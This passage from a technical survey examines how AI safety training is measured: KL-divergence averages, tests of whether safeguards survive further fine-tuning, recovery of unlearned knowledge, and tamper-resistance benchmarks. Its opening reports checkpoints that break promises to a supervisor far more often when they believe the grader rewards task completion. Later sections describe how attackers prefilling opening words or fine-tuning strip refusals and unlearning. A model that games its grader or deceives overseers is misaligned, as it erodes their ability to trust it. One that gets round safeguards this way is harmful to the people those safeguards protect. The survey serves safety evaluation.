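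On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. When the documents set users against developers, or either group against a fictional EU law, the results changed much less. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests, but smaller and less consistent on the other two.

The team then applied the method to honesty, using a task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards completing tasks and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

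| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader have a modest effect at the early checkpoint, where the gap is 16 percentage points, but at the late checkpoint the gap is 78 points. The late checkpoint looks more honest than the early one if it has learned that the grader rewards honesty, and much less honest if it has learned the opposite. Conclusions about how this training affects honesty therefore depend on both the checkpoint and the test.

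The fine-tuning itself complicates the comparison. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made promise-breaking less common than before, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often. Later checkpoints might also learn the documents better, though Højmark and colleagues found that neither this nor the other explanations they examined accounted for the trend. The o3 that OpenAI released had further training, so the results don't describe it. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), recommends auditing checkpoints during training instead of waiting until deployment.

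### Large changes that an average can hide

The KL divergence in the training objective is an average over prompts, so a small value doesn't rule out a drastic change on a few of them. If a model used to comply with one kind of dangerous request 1% of the time and now complies 99% of the time, the KL divergence on those prompts is about 4.5. When they make up one prompt in 10,000, they add only 0.00045 to the average. A limit of 0.1, the target Takakura and colleagues used, would allow such a reversal on 2.2% of all prompts if nothing else changed.

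How far a model appears to have moved from its starting point can depend heavily on the prompts used to measure it. *SAVeR²* (2026) measured a safety-trained model's KL divergence from its starting model on two datasets, and found it high on safety prompts and very low on general ones. The trainers may want this pattern, but an average over both kinds of prompts would mostly reflect the proportion of each.

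Averaging KL divergence over a whole answer can hide where the model changed. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) describes earlier findings that safety training often concentrates most of the KL divergence in the first few tokens. A model trained this way may have learned to open with a refusal but otherwise hardly changed, so an attacker who supplies the opening words may still get a harmful answer. Another model with the same total KL divergence could have changed throughout its answers. Reporting KL divergence by position in the answer, and separately for harmful, harmless and general prompts, would distinguish these cases.

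## Tests of durability: how long the tester trains

In a durability test, the tester fine-tunes a model further after its safety training, then checks whether it still refuses harmful requests or still lacks the knowledge it was trained to forget. These tests matter most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and change their parameters. They also matter to companies that adapt a chatbot to their own documents and don't want to lose the safeguards by accident.

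A durability test has its own stopping rule. The tester chooses the number of steps, the learning rate and the data, and any safeguard survives a test of zero steps. Let H(t) be the share of harmful prompts that get unsafe help after t steps of the tester's training, and h the level at which the tester counts the safeguard as gone. The safeguard's durability is then

$$N_h=\min\{t : H(t)\ge h\}$$

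A test that ends after T steps with the safeguard intact shows only that N_h is greater than T. A medical trial that ends before any patient relapses has the same limitation.

How long the tester trains can also decide which of two safeguards looks better. In this invented example, two models have unlearned dangerous knowledge, and the tester measures what remains with four-option questions, where guessing scores 25% on average.

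| Tester's steps | Safeguard E: questions answered correctly | Safeguard F: questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 100 | 26% | 40% |
| 300 | 30% | 44% |
| 500 | 58% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 48% |

After 300 steps E looks more durable by 14 points, and after 500 steps F does by 12.

### Two safeguards tested again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the tests behind two early claims of durability, one for RepNoise and one for TAR. RepNoise was meant to keep a chat model refusing harmful questions, and TAR was meant to stop a model from regaining knowledge relevant to biological weapons. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which introduced TAR, states that adversaries cannot remove its safeguards "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning".

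The original RepNoise test had no randomness, because the training examples always came in the same order and the model always chose the most likely next word. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the test with five seeds. The published results fell within the range of their runs, but at two of the learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as one without RepNoise.

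Qi and colleagues tested TAR using the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons. The protected model began at chance level, about 25%. The original paper had reported no recovery in two tests and a partial recovery, to about 45%, in a third. When Qi and colleagues ran each test with five seeds, the highest score in each was above 60%, close to that of the model without TAR.

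Whether one bad run matters depends on the claim. A company that adapts a model once mostly cares about the average run. But a claim that nobody can remove a safeguard has to hold in the worst run, because an attacker can try again. The attacker's budget in a test therefore includes the number of seeds as well as the number of training steps.

Small changes to the test setup also changed the verdicts. Another implementation of the same training removed the safeguards more consistently, as did a slightly different training schedule for TAR. The first version of TAR's score rose from about 25% to above 45% without any further training when the test used the model's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read its answers.

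The TAR team released a second version that didn't have this problem, but it often wrote nonsense in reply to harmless biology questions. It scored 4.8% on school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the model without TAR. On MMLU, the general knowledge exam, it scored 55.0%, compared with 65.7%, and keeping 84% of the original score was enough to pass the utility floor in the SemEval contest. The second version's low scores on questions about weapons may therefore partly reflect general damage.

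Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state which attacks a safeguard should withstand, as manufacturers do for safes. For example, a TL-15 rating means a safe can resist an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

### Ordinary fine-tuning and the number of epochs

Harmless data can also weaken a safeguard. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much the result depends on details that most papers set once and don't vary. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two sets of everyday instructions, Dolly and Alpaca, with 14,624 examples each. They trained every combination with five seeds for five epochs and saved a checkpoint after each epoch. Further runs in which Llama trained on its own answers brought the total to 150 checkpoints. They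 gave each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests and used a judge model to determine how many it fulfilled.

Fine-tuning substantially raised the share of fulfilled requests in all four combinations of model and data. The size of the rise depended partly on the random seed. In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned but link to the versions without that training, so it is unclear how much safety training the models had to lose.

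If the five scores in that case came from a normal distribution, a range of 9 points would suggest a standard deviation of about 4. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, so a safeguard that really lowered harmful compliance by 5 points could easily look useless or twice as good as it is. Averaging over five seeds for each model would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to about 2.5 points. Scores varied less in most of the other cases.

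Part of the variation comes from the test itself. Fraser and colleagues ran the same checkpoint through the same requests five times, with some randomness in word choice. The results differed between runs, usually by more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

Earlier studies differed on whether more epochs do more damage. Fraser and colleagues cite a paper led by Qi, in which the rate of harmful answers fell slightly between one epoch and five, and a 2024 paper by Lyu and colleagues, in which it generally rose with the number of epochs. In Fraser and colleagues' own experiments, the rate rose or stayed at its higher level in all four combinations. Differences in models, data and settings could explain the different results, and chance could explain some of them too, since researchers usually run such experiments only once.

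The runs on Llama's own answers show that the number of epochs can reverse a tester's conclusion about whether fine-tuning improves or harms safety. With the Dolly questions, the model was safer after one epoch than it was at the start, but slightly less safe than at the start after enough further training. Training on the original human-written answers reduced safety far more, which suggests that new content matters more than the process of fine-tuning itself.

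### Slow decline, then collapse

A short test is especially misleading if safety declines slowly at first. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model during fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples. They used a reward model to score the safety of its answers and measured how far its parameters had moved toward those of a copy trained on harmful answers.

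Early in the run, the parameters moved quickly in that direction while the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the movement slowed, but the score dropped below 1. A tester who stopped in the early phase and extrapolated the trend would have expected the safeguard to last much longer than it did. The same two phases appeared in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. In the sixth, the score fell more evenly.

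Their main experiments test which training examples do the most damage. They ranked harmless examples by predicted risk, formed five sets of 1,000 and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set for ten epochs. At a learning rate of 0.00005, the copies gave harmful answers to 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6% of harmful questions, from the riskiest set to the safest. At 0.00001, the riskiest set produced only 13.9%, less than half of what the second-riskiest produced at the higher rate.

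The five sets ranked in the same order at every learning rate tested. The results can therefore be used to compare sets tested at the same rate, but not to compare a set in this paper with one that another team tested at a different rate. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang and colleagues report their main comparison after 300 steps and extend selected runs to 1,000 steps to check whether the loss of safety lasts.

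### Rankings that held, in image generators

*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) also provides evidence that rankings are stable. It compares methods for suppressing content such as nudity and violence in text-to-image diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture that fits a written description. The tester fine-tunes each protected model on harmless pictures and captions, then checks whether unsafe images return.

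Alam and colleagues repeated this at learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0001, leaving the other settings unchanged. Higher rates weakened the safeguards more, but the decline was smooth and the ranking of the methods did not change. This is good evidence that a benchmark can use a single learning rate without favouring a particular method.

The check is also limited to "representative" methods rather than all eleven in the benchmark, and the listed settings include only one random seed. The paper describes the learning rate in its main experiments as in the middle of the range, but its table of settings gives 0.0001, which is the top of that range.

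The order was less stable when more than the learning rate changed. The benchmark's light version of the test trains only small added modules for one to three epochs, while the heavy version trains the whole image-generating network for 10 to 20. UCE, one of the safety methods, ranked seventh of eleven in the light version and second in the heavy one. STEREO scored 0.92 in the light version and 0.38 in the heavy one. The rank correlation between the two versions is about 0.6. Since they differ in both training length and the parameters they change, the results can't show how much of the reordering is due to length.

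The scores themselves are hard to interpret. The published formula is

$$R=\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}$$

where Δ is the rise in harmfulness after fine-tuning. A model that doesn't change at all should therefore score 0.5. SalUn, another method, started with a harmfulness of only 0.2%, so even a fall to zero could raise its score only to 0.55. Its listed scores are 0.73 in the heavy version and 1.00 in the light one. Alam and colleagues must have calculated the scores in some other way, so the order of the methods is more informative than the distances between them.

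### When the test teaches the material again

A durability test can also be too long. If the tester trains an unlearned model on the forgotten material, the model may learn it from scratch, as a model that had never seen it would. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) raises this objection to the common finding that unlearned knowledge is easy to recover. It argues that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model, and recommends adding as little as possible.

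Models first learn TOFU's invented facts through fine-tuning, so a tester who fine-tunes on the same questions for long enough should expect any capable model to answer them, including the retain model. A high final score would then not show whether unlearning had worked.

Dorna and colleagues deal with this in OpenUnlearning by giving a retain model the same further training. Let k be the share of forget-set questions a model answers correctly, with U for the unlearned model and R for the retain model. The recovery ratio divides the retain model's gain by the unlearned model's gain and caps the result at 1:

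$$r=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{k_R^{\text{after}}-k_R^{\text{before}}}{k_U^{\text{after}}-k_U^{\text{before}}}\right\}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the unlearned model regained the material no faster than the retain model learned it. Dorna and colleagues calculate the ratio in the same way but use it to rate measures of forgetting rather than unlearning methods. In this invented example, both models answer 20% of the questions correctly before the test.

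| Tester's steps | Retain model | Unlearned model | Recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 50% | 2/30 = 0.07 |
| 50 | 50% | 80% | 30/60 = 0.50 |
| 500 | 95% | 95% | 75/75 = 1.00 |

After 50 steps of training, the unlearned model's score had risen 60 points to 80%. The same training raised the retain model's score by 30 points, so only half of the unlearned model's gain needs another explanation, such as traces of the original knowledge. The 80% score alone therefore doesn't show that unlearning failed completely.

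The ratio also depends on how long the tester trains. After 500 steps, both models answer nearly every question correctly, and the difference that was obvious after 10 steps has disappeared. After very few steps, the retain model's gain is so small that a few lucky answers could double the ratio. Reporting the ratio at several training lengths is more informative than reporting it at only one.

The ratio compares gains, so it doesn't reflect the unlearned model's score before the test. A model that has hardly unlearned anything might go from 60% to 90% in 50 steps. It would get a perfect ratio of 1 because the retain model also gains 30 points. An over-unlearned model that goes from 0% to 50% ends level with the retain model but gets only 0.6. A model too damaged to learn much might gain 10 points, for a ratio of 3, which is capped at 1. Testers therefore need to report the scores before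 the test and the model's utility alongside the ratio.

Testers also need a retain model, and its results vary with its training seed. For knowledge from a large model's original training, testers can reduce re-teaching by training on some of the forgotten facts and testing the model on others that can't be inferred from them. Qi and colleagues also recovered much of a TAR-trained model's score on the biology questions by training it on text that TAR was meant to leave alone. Re-teaching is a less likely explanation for that recovery, though related biology in the text could still have helped.

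### What later benchmarks fix and vary

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, fix the length of the test and measure the model throughout. Their benchmark trains each model for 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002 and tests it at the start and after every 100 steps. At step t, safety S(t) is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability C(t) is its average accuracy on three general tests. The final score is the area under the product of the two. The reported values are between 0 and 1, so the score appears to be the average over the run:

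$$\text{TRI}=\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

If a safeguard holds for 400 steps and then fails, an average over the run reflects those 400 steps, which a test only at the end would miss. The average still depends on T. In the invented example at the start of this section, assuming equal capability, safeguard E does better over 500 steps because its model answers 34% of the dangerous questions on average, against 41% for F. Over 1,000 steps F does better, with 44% against 48% for E.

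Dahlgren and Muhamed compared eleven models. TAR came last with a score of 0.145 because its average capability was only 0.144. Its average safety of 0.917 means it answered about 8% of the biology questions correctly, far below chance, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer.

Llama 3 with latent adversarial training, a defence that disturbs the model's internal activity during training, scored 0.321. An undefended Llama 3.1 model of the same size scored 0.316. The difference of 0.005 is too small to count as an improvement, because the undefended model's score changed by 0.022 when Dahlgren and Muhamed halved the batch size, the number of texts per training step. Each test also had only 100 questions, and the two models come from different releases.

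The score depends on both how little a model knows about the dangerous subject and how well its safeguard lasts. A capable general model that never learned much biology could score highly throughout the run without any safeguard. The two highest-scoring models, Phi-3-Mini and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, had no special defence against tampering. Reporting each model's change from its own starting point would help distinguish a lasting safeguard from a lack of knowledge.

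The benchmark uses four kinds of training data, and the leading models stayed ahead on all of them. It varies the batch size for one model but doesn't vary the learning rate or the length of the test. The same number of steps can also mean different amounts of training in different studies. With 8 texts per step, 500 steps cover 4,000 texts, but with the 64 examples per step that Fraser and colleagues used, they would cover 32,000. Dahlgren and Muhamed publish each model's safety and capability throughout the run, so readers can apply a shorter limit themselves, but a longer limit would require new training.
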